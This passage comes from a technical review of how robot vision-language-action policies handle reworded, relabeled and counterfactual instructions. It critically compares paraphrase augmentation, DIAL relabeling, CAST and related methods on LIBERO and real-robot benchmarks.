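Zhan and colleagues' results give a more mixed answer. They fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO with and without paraphrases from a vision-language model, for 30,000 steps each. They then tested them on five kinds of rewording of the Goal commands, written by a different model:

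| Rewording of "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" | π0 | π0 with paraphrases | π0.5 | π0.5 with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or light rephrasing | 91.4 | 92.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Irrelevant remark added ("Once you've got a steady hold …") | 55.8 | 83.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Objects described instead of named | 7.4 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Steps or final state spelled out ("… then release it once it is stable") | 28.4 | 71.2 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
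| Another object mentioned ("Regardless of the drawers …") | 42.4 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Average | 45.1 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

Training on paraphrases raised π0's average by almost 22 points but left π0.5's unchanged. π0.5 had little room to improve on the milder rewordings. It had plenty of room on commands that described the objects, such as one that called the wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", but it gained only one point. People are unlikely to talk to a robot that way, but the result fits the analysis of the loss. Such descriptions were probably far outside the training paraphrases, so the outcome depended on what the policy could already do.

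The results also depend on which model writes the test. Excluding the light rephrasings, paraphrase training changed π0.5's score from 70.7% to 70.3% on the test written by ChatGPT-5.2, from 63.3% to 69.4% on DeepSeek-R1's, and from 67.1% to 69.1% on Qwen3.5's. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the policy learned the intent behind the commands and not just the style of the model that wrote its paraphrases. The gain on unfamiliar styles supports the claim that it learned more than style. It is harder to accept that the policy learned the intent, because it still fails about two thirds of the time on described objects, whichever model writes the descriptions.

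Their results on missing commands are slightly worrying. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 25% of the LIBERO tasks before paraphrase training and 42% after it. With "Do something", its success rose from 26% to 40%. A robot that performs the right task without being told what it is must be relying on the scene, though Zhan and colleagues count this as resilience. Paraphrase training may have strengthened that reliance in π0, since the loss does not penalize it when the picture identifies the task. It did not have this effect on π0.5, whose success with a blank instruction fell from 50% to 46%. Testing the retrained π0 with wrong instructions would be more informative than testing it with blank ones.

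Two other teams isolated the effect of paraphrases on LIBERO-Plus. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with only 0.9 billion parameters on 800 paraphrases of the 40 LIBERO commands, including some with new object names such as "cooktop". On the Spatial suite, removing the paraphrases lowered success on altered commands by 12.3 points but did not change success under the benchmark's six other kinds of disturbance. Even with the paraphrases, the full policy's success on the longer tasks of the Long suite fell from 92.0% on the standard benchmark to 68.9% with altered commands, compared with 94.8% for the best rival on the same altered commands.

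*RoVLA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a policy with no earlier training on robot data. Adding about fifteen paraphrases per demonstration raised success on altered commands from 68.4% to 89.5%. It also lowered success by 3.2 points when objects had moved and by 1.9 points when the robot started from a different position. Luo and colleagues suggest that training a policy to ignore wording may also make it less sensitive to important visual details. This remains a conjecture, because the drops are small and come from a single evaluation.

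The sizes of these gains can't be compared across papers. Wang and colleagues found that the policy with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para, and they warn that any single score for language robustness depends heavily on how the rewordings were made. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, and in all of them paraphrases helped policies that initially handled rewording badly.

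### Adding a penalty for inconsistency

Since the aim is for a policy to act alike under equivalent commands, a developer might add a term that penalizes it for acting differently. Li and colleagues tried this on OpenVLA. For each example, they ran the policy on the same image with the canonical instruction ℓ₀ and with a paraphrase ℓ₁, and minimized:

½ L(π(o, ℓ₀), a) + ½ L(π(o, ℓ₁), a) + λ D(π(o, ℓ₀), π(o, ℓ₁))

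D is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the policy's predictions of each action value. It fell from 6.62 to 0.06, so training did minimize the term, but the term made no detectable difference to the robot's success. With λ = 1, the paraphrase cost was −2.8 points, compared with −4.0 for the same mixture of commands without the term and +2.0 for training on paraphrases alone. With λ = 0.1, it was +1.2. All of these are within the noise.

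The squared-error identity explains why. Imitating the same recorded action under every wording already penalizes differences between the actions predicted for those wordings, so the extra term is mostly redundant.

It may also carry a risk, because a policy can reduce D to zero by ignoring its command, and only the imitation terms prevent that. With λ = 1, success with a wrong instruction was 4.8%, compared with 2.8% for training on paraphrases alone, and the language share was 94% instead of 97%. These differences are too small to be evidence of harm, but developers who use such a term should check the language share afterwards.

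Luo and colleagues' results suggest that their policy needed more varied instructions, which is what Li and colleagues found. Luo and colleagues instead conclude that exposure to varied instructions is not enough without explicit constraints, and they credit their large gains on altered commands to a set of "multi-consistency constraints". The part of their method that concerns instructions is ordinary sampling from a set of paraphrases, with no additional loss. Of their two consistency losses, one applies to the stages by which the policy refines a movement, and the other to disturbances to the image features and the robot's state. Together, these two losses raised success on altered commands from 64.5% to 69.6%, and adding the paraphrases raised it to 91.5%.

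*RobustVLA* (2025) offers some support for explicit penalties. In its experiments on π0, training on random disturbances failed under most kinds of instruction noise, perhaps because the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances. A version with separate penalties for sensitivity to disturbed inputs and to disturbed actions was more robust in 14 of 17 tests than versions lacking either penalty. But those tests also cover noise in images, actions and surroundings, so they don't show that a consistency penalty helps with paraphrases.

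One potential advantage of a consistency term over imitation is that it needs no recorded action. In principle, a developer could apply it to two wordings of a command that nobody has demonstrated. The policy would then learn to treat the two wordings the same way, but it would not learn what either one means.

### How many paraphrases, and how often to use them

Most of these teams used similar numbers of paraphrases. Li and colleagues used 21 per task, Lee and colleagues used 20, and Luo and colleagues used about 15 per demonstration. *CoBoVLA* (2026) used many more, with 105 to 117 for each Goal command in its collection of 27,222.

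*In-Context VLA* (2026) varied the number of templates from 1 to 48. Success on the original phrasing was near its maximum with very few templates, but success on unfamiliar phrasings kept rising until about 24. A developer who measured only success on the original phrasing would therefore stop adding templates too early. The templates varied the wording of spatial information inserted into the prompt, not the user's command, so 24 is at best a rough guide for rewriting commands.

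The mixing rate p is the probability that training replaces the original command with a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues set p to 0.8 so that training still included the wording used in standard tests. Li and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiment, and OpenVLA, which had learned the original commands in earlier fine-tuning, still succeeded in 81.6% of runs that used them. Lowering p to 0.5 gave success rates of 82.4% on the original commands and 78.4% on paraphrases. Neither rate differs enough from the result at p = 1 to show which setting is better.

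Success on the original commands depended more on the learning rate and number of steps Li and colleagues used in retraining than on the paraphrases. With five times the learning rate and 5,000 steps, success fell from 85.6% to 75.6%, but the control fell almost as far, to 76.8%. For OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, retraining lowered success by 3.2 points on the original commands and raised it by 7.2 on paraphrases, and the control again lost about as much on the originals. Including paraphrases in the first round of fine-tuning may avoid this loss. When Zhan and colleagues did this, success on the original commands rose from 94.2% to 94.6% for π0 and from 95.2% to 98.3% for π0.5.

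### When a paraphrase changes the task

A faulty paraphrase does more damage in training than in a test, where it makes one result hard to interpret. In training, it pairs a command for one thing with a recording of another, and this wrong label teaches the policy to ignore the difference.

This could be a problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, since one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 test paraphrases changed the task and rejected them. On Spatial, 107 of the 250 runs with free rephrasings used a rejected paraphrase, and the same free rephrasings were in the training pool.

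If those judgements are right, a policy that follows meaning should do worse on the original task when it receives a rejected paraphrase than when it receives an accepted one. The control did, with a paraphrase cost of −40.2 points for rejected paraphrases and −25.9 for accepted ones. The gap was smaller for the retrained policy, at −1.9 for rejected paraphrases and +4.9 for accepted ones. The retrained policy may have learned to overlook real differences between commands, or the researcher may have been too strict about phrases that describe where a bowl is. Li and colleagues say that one person's labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The unchanged language share isn't enough either, because a policy can distinguish ten very different commands and still miss a subtle change in one of them.

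Other teams have checked their paraphrases less. Lee and colleagues measured the vocabulary of theirs but say that they would need a separate evaluation to establish whether the paraphrases mean the same as the originals. Some of their substitutions work only in certain scenes. For example, "dark bowl" can replace "black bowl" unless there is also a navy bowl on the table. A language model that is given only the text cannot detect this ambiguity. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) therefore gives a vision-language model the first camera frame along with the command, so that the new wordings can refer to visible features and positions.

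## Relabeling demonstrations by what they show

A language model that rewrites a command without seeing the demonstration can only restate what the command already contains. Suppose three cans stand in a row, and the arm takes the left can in some demonstrations labelled "pick coke can" and the right can in others. The rewrite "grab the cola" fits both groups, so it can't help a policy decide which can to take. A model that looks at each recording can label it "pick the left can" or "pick the right can".

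Information theory makes this limit exact. Let I(a; ℓ | o) be the information that the instruction ℓ carries about the action a for a policy that already has the observation o. A rewritten instruction ℓ′ depends on the demonstration only through ℓ, so:

I(a; ℓ′ | o) ≤ I(a; ℓ | o)

The limit doesn't apply to relabeling, because a relabeled instruction depends on the recording itself. If people did different things in similar scenes under the same command, relabeling can describe those differences, and a policy then has to use the descriptions to fit its training data. Relabeling can therefore help with the first condition for tracking meaning and also with the second, that different requests produce different behaviour.

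### How DIAL chooses instructions

Xiao and colleagues introduced this method for real robots and called it DIAL. Reinforcement learning researchers were already relabeling recordings with the goals an agent happened to reach. DIAL uses a vision-language model to decide which descriptions fit a robot's recording.

The team had 80,000 demonstrations from a one-armed mobile robot working in an office kitchen. Its operators had followed 551 fixed commands, such as "pick water bottle", and 342 of these were to move one object near another. Annotators looked at the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and wrote how they would tell a robot to get from one to the other. Each demonstration received two descriptions, giving 5,600 pairs of demonstrations and descriptions.

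Xiao and colleagues used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP, a model from OpenAI that represents images and sentences as vectors and gives a picture and its caption similar ones. CLIP's image network encodes the first and last frames, and a small added network combines the results into one vector v for the whole demonstration. The text network turns the description into a vector t. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product t·v is their cosine similarity. For a batch of B pairs, training minimizes:

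L = −Σₙ [ log( exp(tₙ·vₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(tₖ·vₙ/α) ) + log( exp(tₙ·vₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(tₙ·vₖ/α) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability that CLIP picks the right description for demonstration n from all those in the batch, and the second contains the probability that it picks the right demonstration for description n. The temperature α controls how sharply these probabilities favour the best match. The loss treats every other description in the batch as wrong for demonstration n, even if it is accurate.

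CLIP labelled the demonstrations much less accurately when the team skipped the fine-tuning, or when they skipped the pretraining and trained it on the robot data from random starting weights.

DIAL doesn't compose a label for each recording. It chooses from a list of 18,719 candidate instructions, about half written by people and half by GPT-3, and CLIP scores every candidate against every demonstration. Xiao and colleagues tried two rules for deciding which candidates to keep:

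- **Top-k** keeps the k candidates with the highest cosine similarity, however poor the match.
- **Min-p** converts the similarities into probabilities, P(ℓ | v) = exp(t_ℓ·v/α) / Σ exp(t·v/α), where the sum runs over all the candidates. It keeps those with a probability of at least p. A demonstration can receive up to 1/p labels, or none.

Finally, the team trained a policy on the 5,600 human-labelled pairs, the 80,000 demonstrations with their original commands, and the relabeled demonstrations.

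### The green can

The published version of the paper shows the ten descriptions that CLIP ranked highest for a demonstration whose original command was "place green can in white bowl". Xiao and colleagues marked whether each description was accurate. The descriptions are shortened here.

| Candidate | Probability | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| green can into the bowl at the left side of the table | 0.224 | yes |
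| green can from the table into a white cup | 0.141 | yes |
| green can close to the water bottle, into the bowl | 0.121 | no |
| green can into the plastic white bowl | 0.070 | yes |
| green can from the bottom right of the table, into the white bowl | 0.066 | yes |
| silver can into the white bowl | 0.043 | no |
| blue can into the white paper bowl | 0.042 | no |
| green can from the bottom left side of the table | 0.039 | no |
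| green can from the bottom side of the table, into a bowl | 0.034 | yes |
| Red Bull can into the white bowl | 0.024 | no |

With k = 3, the policy would learn from the first three candidates, including the false one about the water bottle. With p = 0.2, it would learn only from the first, which adds the position of the bowl to the original command.

The probabilities are only a rough guide to whether a description is true. CLIP gave the correct "bottom right" a probability of 0.066 and the incorrect "bottom left" 0.039, a small difference for two descriptions that can't both be right. The probabilities also sum to 1 across the candidates. If the list contained five equally good descriptions of a demonstration, none could score above 0.2, so min-p can reject a true description because other true descriptions are on the list.

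### Success on sixty new instructions

Xiao and colleagues tested each policy in 80 runs on 60 instructions that were not in its training data. Of the instructions, 34 were spatial ("pick the can in the middle"), 16 rephrased an original command ("grab the blue pepsi"), and 10, which the team called semantic, asked for skills outside the original commands ("move the green bag away from the others"). The table gives success rates in percent for DIAL with p = 0.2 and four comparison policies.

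| Augmentation | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 60.0 | 15.4 | 42.5 |
| Random noise added to the encoded instruction | 36.0 | 40.0 | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Word synonyms | 28.0 | 46.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | 28.0 | 46.7 | 23.1 | 30.0 |
| DIAL | 68.0 | 66.7 | 30.8 | 60.0 |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement of over 41%, which is the relative gain from 42.5% to 60.0%, or 17.5 percentage points. Google's page for the paper gives a different figure, "up to 30%", for the improvement over earlier methods.

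The percentages are consistent with 50 spatial, 15 rephrased and 13 semantic runs, which leaves two of the 80 unexplained. If these counts are right, DIAL had 14 more successes than the policy without augmentation: 11 on spatial instructions, two on semantic ones and one on a rephrased one. The overall difference is slightly more than two standard errors if the runs were independent, so it is probably real. But one extra success in about 15 runs is almost no evidence that DIAL helps with paraphrases.

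The spatial gain is more interesting because the original commands did not make these spatial distinctions. In a small demonstration that always started from the same scene with three cans, the DIAL policy took the left, middle or right can as instructed. The policies without DIAL repeated one motion or took a can at random.

The policy may still not have understood "left" in general. Xiao and colleagues removed a test instruction only if it exactly matched a training instruction after standardizing punctuation and capitals. "Liftt the fruit" therefore counted as new because of its typo, and some of the other test instructions may have differed from training ones by only a word or two. The failures also suggest that the policy could miss how words relate to each other. When told to move the orange near the chip bag, it reversed the roles of the two objects.

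People wrote 86.3% of the instructions that CLIP selected, and GPT-3 wrote 13.7%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that CLIP favoured human wording because they had fine-tuned it only on human descriptions. They also counted a sentence as human if both people and GPT-3 had produced it. DIAL is therefore better evidence for spreading a small set of human descriptions over a large dataset than for using a language model to write instructions.

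The original human-labeled pairs still mattered after relabeling. A policy trained on those pairs alone succeeded in 27.5% of runs, and adding the relabeled demonstrations raised this to 47.5%. Adding the same relabeled data to the 80,000 demonstrations with fixed commands raised success only from 33.8% to 36.7%. One possible reason is that the relabeled data contained many errors, and the human labels helped the policy learn what the words meant.

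### Why the text-only versions did worse

In DIAL's comparisons, all three methods that changed the text without using the recording did worse than no augmentation. The texts they produced were often not faithful, which may explain why they didn't help while faithful paraphrases did on LIBERO.

The synonym method replaced single words with alternatives from a fixed list. The list includes "half dome" and "chalice" for "bowl", "fiery" for "jalapeno", "recycleable" for "bottle" and "correctly" for "upright". Training on instructions with these substitutions, such as putting a can in a white chalice, is unlikely to teach a robot much about how people talk. The method can also change "orange" to "a small orange" or "a large orange", which adds a size that may be wrong.

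A more serious problem with the GPT-3 method is that it may add false details to instructions. One of the two prompts in the paper's appendix asks GPT-3 to imagine variations of a task with different objects, locations and obstacles. This prompt can turn "pick up the orange" into "retrieve the orange from the sink". Xiao and colleagues designed it to produce invented details because CLIP would later remove the ones that didn't fit. The GPT-3 method has no such filter, so with this prompt it would have trained the policy on many false instructions.

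The appendix is inconsistent about which prompt produced the rewrites. One passage names the first prompt, while another names the second, which was supposed to produce equivalent sentences. As printed, the second prompt asks GPT-3 to list tasks that a robot could do with given objects, not to paraphrase, and a third passage describes it as the source of test instructions. Neither prompt would reliably produce faithful rewrites.

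Invented locations may partly explain why the GPT-3 rewrites lowered success on spatial instructions from 46% to 28%, because inventing them would attach words such as "left" to recordings almost at random. They can't be the whole explanation, since the synonym method invented no locations and also scored 28%. Chance may also have contributed. With 80 runs per policy, the overall loss is less than two standard errors for GPT-3 rewrites and about two for synonyms.

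### Accurate labels or more labels

Keeping more candidates gives a policy more varied text, but more of it is wrong. Human raters checked CLIP's 20 best candidates for each of 50 demonstrations. The twentieth candidate was accurate only 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues trained a policy at each of six settings:

| Rule | Relabeled demonstrations | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
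|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| k = 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| k = 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| p = 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| p = 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| p = 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The two settings with the least accurate labels did worse than the 42.5% achieved without augmentation, even though one of them added 800,000 labelled demonstrations. The two best settings added the fewest labelled demonstrations. With p = 0.2, more than half of the 80,000 demonstrations received no new label, since there were only 38,516 labels.

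The best policy was trained on relabeled data in which nearly a third of the labels were wrong. These errors may do limited damage because the policy predicts a probability for each possible action value. If the wrong labels pair an instruction with many different actions, the right action can still be the most likely one. Many false labels are also partly true, like the one that calls the green can silver but names the right bowl. Consistent errors would be worse, because if CLIP regularly confused left with right, the policy would learn to confuse them too.

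The headline result of 60.0% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the setting that did best of six on the test instructions. Xiao and colleagues write that they chose settings by label accuracy, but p = 0.3 had more accurate labels than p = 0.2. Success averaged 48% across all six settings, about six points above the policy without augmentation.

### Commands for longer and shorter stretches of behaviour

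DIAL gives each new label to a whole demonstration. Later methods label behaviour at several levels, from a whole task such as making coffee to shorter actions within it, such as picking up the mug.

In *SPRINT*, Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues (2023) built longer tasks from shorter ones. They started with recordings in which people had labelled each step, and had a language model, LLaMA-13B, summarize the labels of consecutive steps. "Put a mug in the coffee machine" and "push the brew button" could become "make coffee", which labelled both steps together. This made 2.5 times as many training instructions in ALFRED, a household simulator, and twice as many for a real robot arm. The model received only the labels people had written, not the images, so SPRINT lies between rewriting and relabeling.

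SPRINT also joins steps from different recordings. Its policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded behaviour to estimate Q(s, a, z), a measure of how likely the robot is to complete instruction z if it takes action a in state s. To combine a step A from one recording with a step B from another, Zhang and colleagues labelled both "A and B" and set the reward to:

- 1 at the end of B;
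- Q(s, a, z_B) at the end of A, where z_B is the instruction for B;
- 0 everywhere else.

The middle rule rewards finishing A only to the extent that the robot could go on to complete B from there. On 100 unseen ALFRED tasks with instructions written by people, the full method achieved an average return of 1.94, which is roughly the number of steps completed. The average return fell to 1.75 without the joined recordings and to 0.37 without the summaries as well. Keeping the joined recordings but setting the middle reward to zero gave 0.50, which was worse than not joining recordings at all.

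Most of this gain came from longer tasks. On single-step tasks, SPRINT did about as well as a policy that had imitated the human-labelled steps. The summaries evidently taught the policy to continue through several steps, but there is little sign that they helped it follow individual instructions better.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, went in the other direction and divided recordings into smaller pieces. They used Bridge, a collection of real recordings from a small robot arm. Their software extracted the arm's motions, tracked the relevant objects and located the gripper in each frame. Gemini 2.0, a model from Google, then used these measurements to divide each demonstration into subtasks and write several commands for each. The 38,000 original labels grew to 206,000 subtasks and nearly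 two million commands, in six styles:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot";
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot";
- simple motions, such as "move left";
- paths for the gripper, given as pixel positions in the camera image;
- points, which give the pixel position of an object or place;
- combinations of these.

At each moment of training, the policy received one of the matching commands at random. The resulting "Steerable Policy" could complete nearly every test task when a person watched the robot and chose commands in any style. Commands that described simple motions worked best for tasks involving left and right, while commands that used points and paths worked best for objects whose names were not in the training data.

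Pointing helps because relabeling can't teach a policy the name of something that no recording shows. In one example, a robot given the command "grasp the screw" repeatedly picked up a piece of corn or a mushroom. A command with the screw's pixel position avoids the unknown word, but the model that supplies the position must be able to connect the word "screw" to the object.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues also had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.0, issue the commands instead of a person. When Gemini could use most of the styles, the robot completed 84% of the steps in a set of longer tasks, compared with 64% when Gemini could name only subtasks. An ordinary OpenVLA policy, with no second model, completed 48%. The difference between 84% and 64% is the better measure of what the additional styles contributed, because Gemini gave the commands in both cases.

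Even when told only to "move left", the policy usually moved left and down towards an object if its gripper was empty, and might move left and up towards a container if it was holding something. Although the label was accurate, people in the training recordings had moved left in order to do something, so the policy learned to carry out a plausible task that began with a move to the left. This is often helpful, but the robot may reach for the wrong thing if there are two objects on that side.

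Relabeling also needs recordings with enough variety to describe. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues write that their approach can't easily be applied to LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are nearly alike and the starting positions hardly vary. The information argument implies that new labels add little if the scene and the original command already determine the action.

### Labelling from whole videos

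DIAL uses only the first and last frames, so it can't describe how the robot did something. Newer vision-language models can process the whole recording. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* describes TREAD, a method that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to label LIBERO demonstrations in stages. Gemini is first given the original command and the opening frame, and lists the likely subtasks. It is then given the video and marks when each subtask starts and ends. Asking it to divide the video in a single step gave poor results. Finally, Gemini rewords the commands.

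TREAD divided 82 tasks into 146 subtasks, but its benefits are uncertain. On reworded commands with one goal, the policy π0-FAST succeeded in 47% of runs without augmentation, 77% with the divided demonstrations, and 67% with both divided demonstrations and varied wordings. The standard errors were 20, 7 and 14 points. Another policy, Octo, succeeded in 82%, 76% and 91% of runs under the same three conditions. Across all tests, the full method raised average success from 49% to 53% for π0-FAST and from 41% to 47% for Octo, with standard errors of 10 points or more. The team also chose which stage of training to evaluate based on test performance, which makes small gains harder to trust.

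In one of TREAD's tests, the robot gets a familiar command in a familiar scene, but the training data never paired the two, so it has to follow the command instead of repeating a task it learned in that scene. On commands with one goal, Octo succeeded in 7% of runs without augmentation and 27% when the only augmentation was dividing the demonstrations. Adding varied wordings did not raise the success rate further. Labelling the parts of a demonstration may have helped Octo more than describing them in different ways.

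More detailed descriptions can also help a policy without improving its understanding of the user. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model up to ten frames from each segment of a recording and had it write four captions, which described the motion, the scene layout, the arm's position and the segment's purpose. No type of caption was best for every task in a simulated kitchen, so the team trained a second model, the "instructor", to add a suitable caption to the user's command based on the opening scene. It learned to add nothing for tasks in which every type of caption had lowered success.

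With the instructor, average success in the kitchen tasks was five percentage points higher than with training on the original labels. This was within three points of the result from choosing the best caption type for each task afterwards, though that result is probably too high because picking the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. The user's command kept its original wording in all these tests, so the gain came from giving the policy more information about the task, not from better handling of paraphrases.

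## Adding instructions that call for a different action

Relabeling helped DIAL's policy follow spatial instructions, but it can't make a policy rely on its instructions if every recording of a scene shows the same task. Counterfactual labels are meant to address this by pairing the same scene with a new instruction and an action that would carry it out.

### When the scene already identifies the task

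Suppose that each instruction ℓ names one task T, and that people's actions depend on the task and the scene but not on the wording. Then:

I(a; ℓ | o) = I(a; T | o) ≤ H(T | o)

H(T | o) is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the policy sees the observation. If each scene has only one task, H(T | o) is zero, and the instruction adds nothing to what the observation reveals about the action. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit, H(ℓ | o), which measures uncertainty about the instruction instead of the task. Giving each such scene twenty equally common paraphrases of its instruction would raise H(ℓ | o) from 0 to 4.3 bits but leave H(T | o) at zero, because all twenty name the same task.

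Consider two training sets. In one, every demonstration in a kitchen scene puts a bowl on the stove, and every demonstration in a grocery scene puts ketchup in a basket. In the other, there is a single scene, where half the demonstrations put the bowl on the stove and half put it on a plate. Take the moment when the robot is holding the bowl and has to move it one way or the other. If the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, the lowest possible losses are:

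| Training set | H(T \| o) | Using the command | Ignoring the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenes, one task each | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| One scene, two tasks | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

If a policy ignores the command, the best it can do in the single scene is give each movement a probability of one half. With a squared-error loss, its best action would be the average of the two movements, which would take the bowl somewhere between the stove and the plate.

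The command matters only around the point where two tasks diverge. Before that point, both tasks require the robot to pick up the same bowl, and soon after it, the arm's position shows where the bowl is going.

When each scene has only one task, training doesn't penalize a policy for ignoring its command. The policy may still use the command, as the original OpenVLA did on the Object suite, where its language share was high.

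*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates H(T | scene) for whole datasets and calls it scene entropy. The four standard LIBERO suites average 0.88 bits. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share a scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10 = 0.83 bits. The other 0.05 bits come from the two Spatial tasks that share a scene.

### How well policies do without a command

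Lian and colleagues trained a policy on camera images alone and compared it with one that also received commands. On 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, the image-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of runs and the policy with commands in 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took released policies trained with commands and removed the commands during testing. The table gives success rates in percent.

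| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, trained with commands | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Lian and colleagues, trained without commands | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, commands removed in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, commands removed in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, commands removed in testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

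On Goal, three of these policies succeeded about one time in ten without commands, as would a policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks. On the other suites, the image-only policy did almost as well as the ordinary one. This shows that the data don't require language, but not whether the ordinary policy used its commands.

Fang and colleagues tested that more directly with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Each command asks for something feasible that the policy had rarely or never been trained to do in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of runs and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulation and on real robots. When the command named a different visible object, every tested policy mostly picked up the original object.

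In 15 of the LIBERO-CF tasks, Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests that the familiar object had been distracting the robot from the one in the command, though a less cluttered table may have made the tasks easier in other ways.

Their proposed correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance, compares the action predicted with the command to the action predicted without it, and exaggerates the difference:

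a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0.5, so a command that would have shifted the predicted action 2 cm to the left shifted it 3 cm. The prediction without a command can come from the same policy, but a separate one trained only on images worked better. With the separate policy, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of runs in which it carried out the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Many of the runs that no longer ended in the original task therefore still failed at the new one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, perhaps because commands had so little effect on its actions to begin with.

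Lian and colleagues build a related correction into training. Their method rewards a policy for making log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)] large, where p(a | o) is the prediction from the image alone. It raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the network, which they also tested by itself, accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. They still call collecting ambiguous scenes the "fundamental solution", and offer their method partly because collecting or annotating robot data again is expensive.

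### How CAST produces new instructions and actions

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, created ambiguity in existing recordings without operating a robot. They began with recordings of wheeled and other mobile robots, most of which had no text, and proceeded as follows:

1. **Name the movements.** Software splits each recording where the robot's heading changes sharply and gives each piece a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
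2. **Describe the recording.** Gemini 2.5 Pro writes instructions that the robot could have been following, then discards those that contradict the sequence of simple commands.
3. **Propose an alternative.** At the boundary between two pieces, Gemini receives the camera image, the recorded movement and the existing instructions. It writes a different instruction and the simple command that would begin to carry it out. Where the robot turned right towards a hallway, for example, it could have turned left towards a door.
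4. **Generate the action.** A small "atomic" policy receives the image and the simple command and produces eight steps of movement.
5. **Add the new example.** The image, the new instruction and the generated movement join the training data.

The atomic policy can follow its commands because the software derived them from the movements. "Turn left" therefore predicts the movement in any scene, and the policy also learned from the recordings to avoid obstacles.

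Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower limit on the information in the instruction. If ℓᵃ is the simple command, then:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o)

The first term grows when the same image appears with several simple commands, and the second is small when the full instruction determines which command applies. With two equally common commands and accurate instructions, the limit is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, as in the scene with two tasks.

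Many of the instructions were inaccurate, which weakens this guarantee. Eleven people judged a sample and accepted about 70% of the counterfactual labels and 60% of the descriptions of recorded behaviour. Most errors concerned how the movement related to the scene, and some of the generated movements would have caused a collision.

The comparison policy was identical except that it learned only from the descriptions of recorded behaviour. Both policies then drove a real robot through hallways, a kitchen and a park. For manipulation, Glossop and colleagues used the Bridge recordings, with the Steerable Policy of Chen, Bhatia and colleagues as the atomic policy. The table shows the total results across the individual commands.

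| Test | With counterfactual labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24/45 | 7/45 |
| Move along or between things | 27/45 | 2/45 |
| Move relative to an object | 17/45 | 14/45 |
| Manipulation with distracting objects | 32/60 | 19/60 |
| Manipulation without them | 35/60 | 32/60 |

The paper reports a 27% improvement for both navigation and cluttered manipulation, but the individual results imply gains of 33 percentage points for navigation and 22 for manipulation. In the manipulation results, the printed total of 35/60 doesn't match the rows.

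As the shortcut argument predicts, counterfactual labels made little difference in the manipulation test where the scene left only one plausible task, and more in the test where it left several. With distracting objects present, the policy trained without these labels put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 runs when told to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth. A policy that always chose the plate would have produced similar scores, although Glossop and colleagues say the tested policy often wavered between options.

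The policy with counterfactual labels did much better even on test commands that contain no direction, such as "move to the orange chair". Some of the generated instructions do include a direction, such as "turn right at the orange table", so a policy could have learned to respond to the word "right" and ignore the table, but this would explain at most part of the gain. The policy did worst on relative positions, succeeding in only 1 of 5 runs at each of "move to the left of the pillar" and "move to the right of the pillar", while the comparison policy succeeded in all ten runs.

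The new movements also lead to places that are not in the recordings. CAST can generate a left turn but not the camera image that would follow it, so the policy gets no further guidance once it has turned. This may be one reason success in the morning tests fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot. The robot often failed to resume its task afterwards.

### New tasks in familiar scenes

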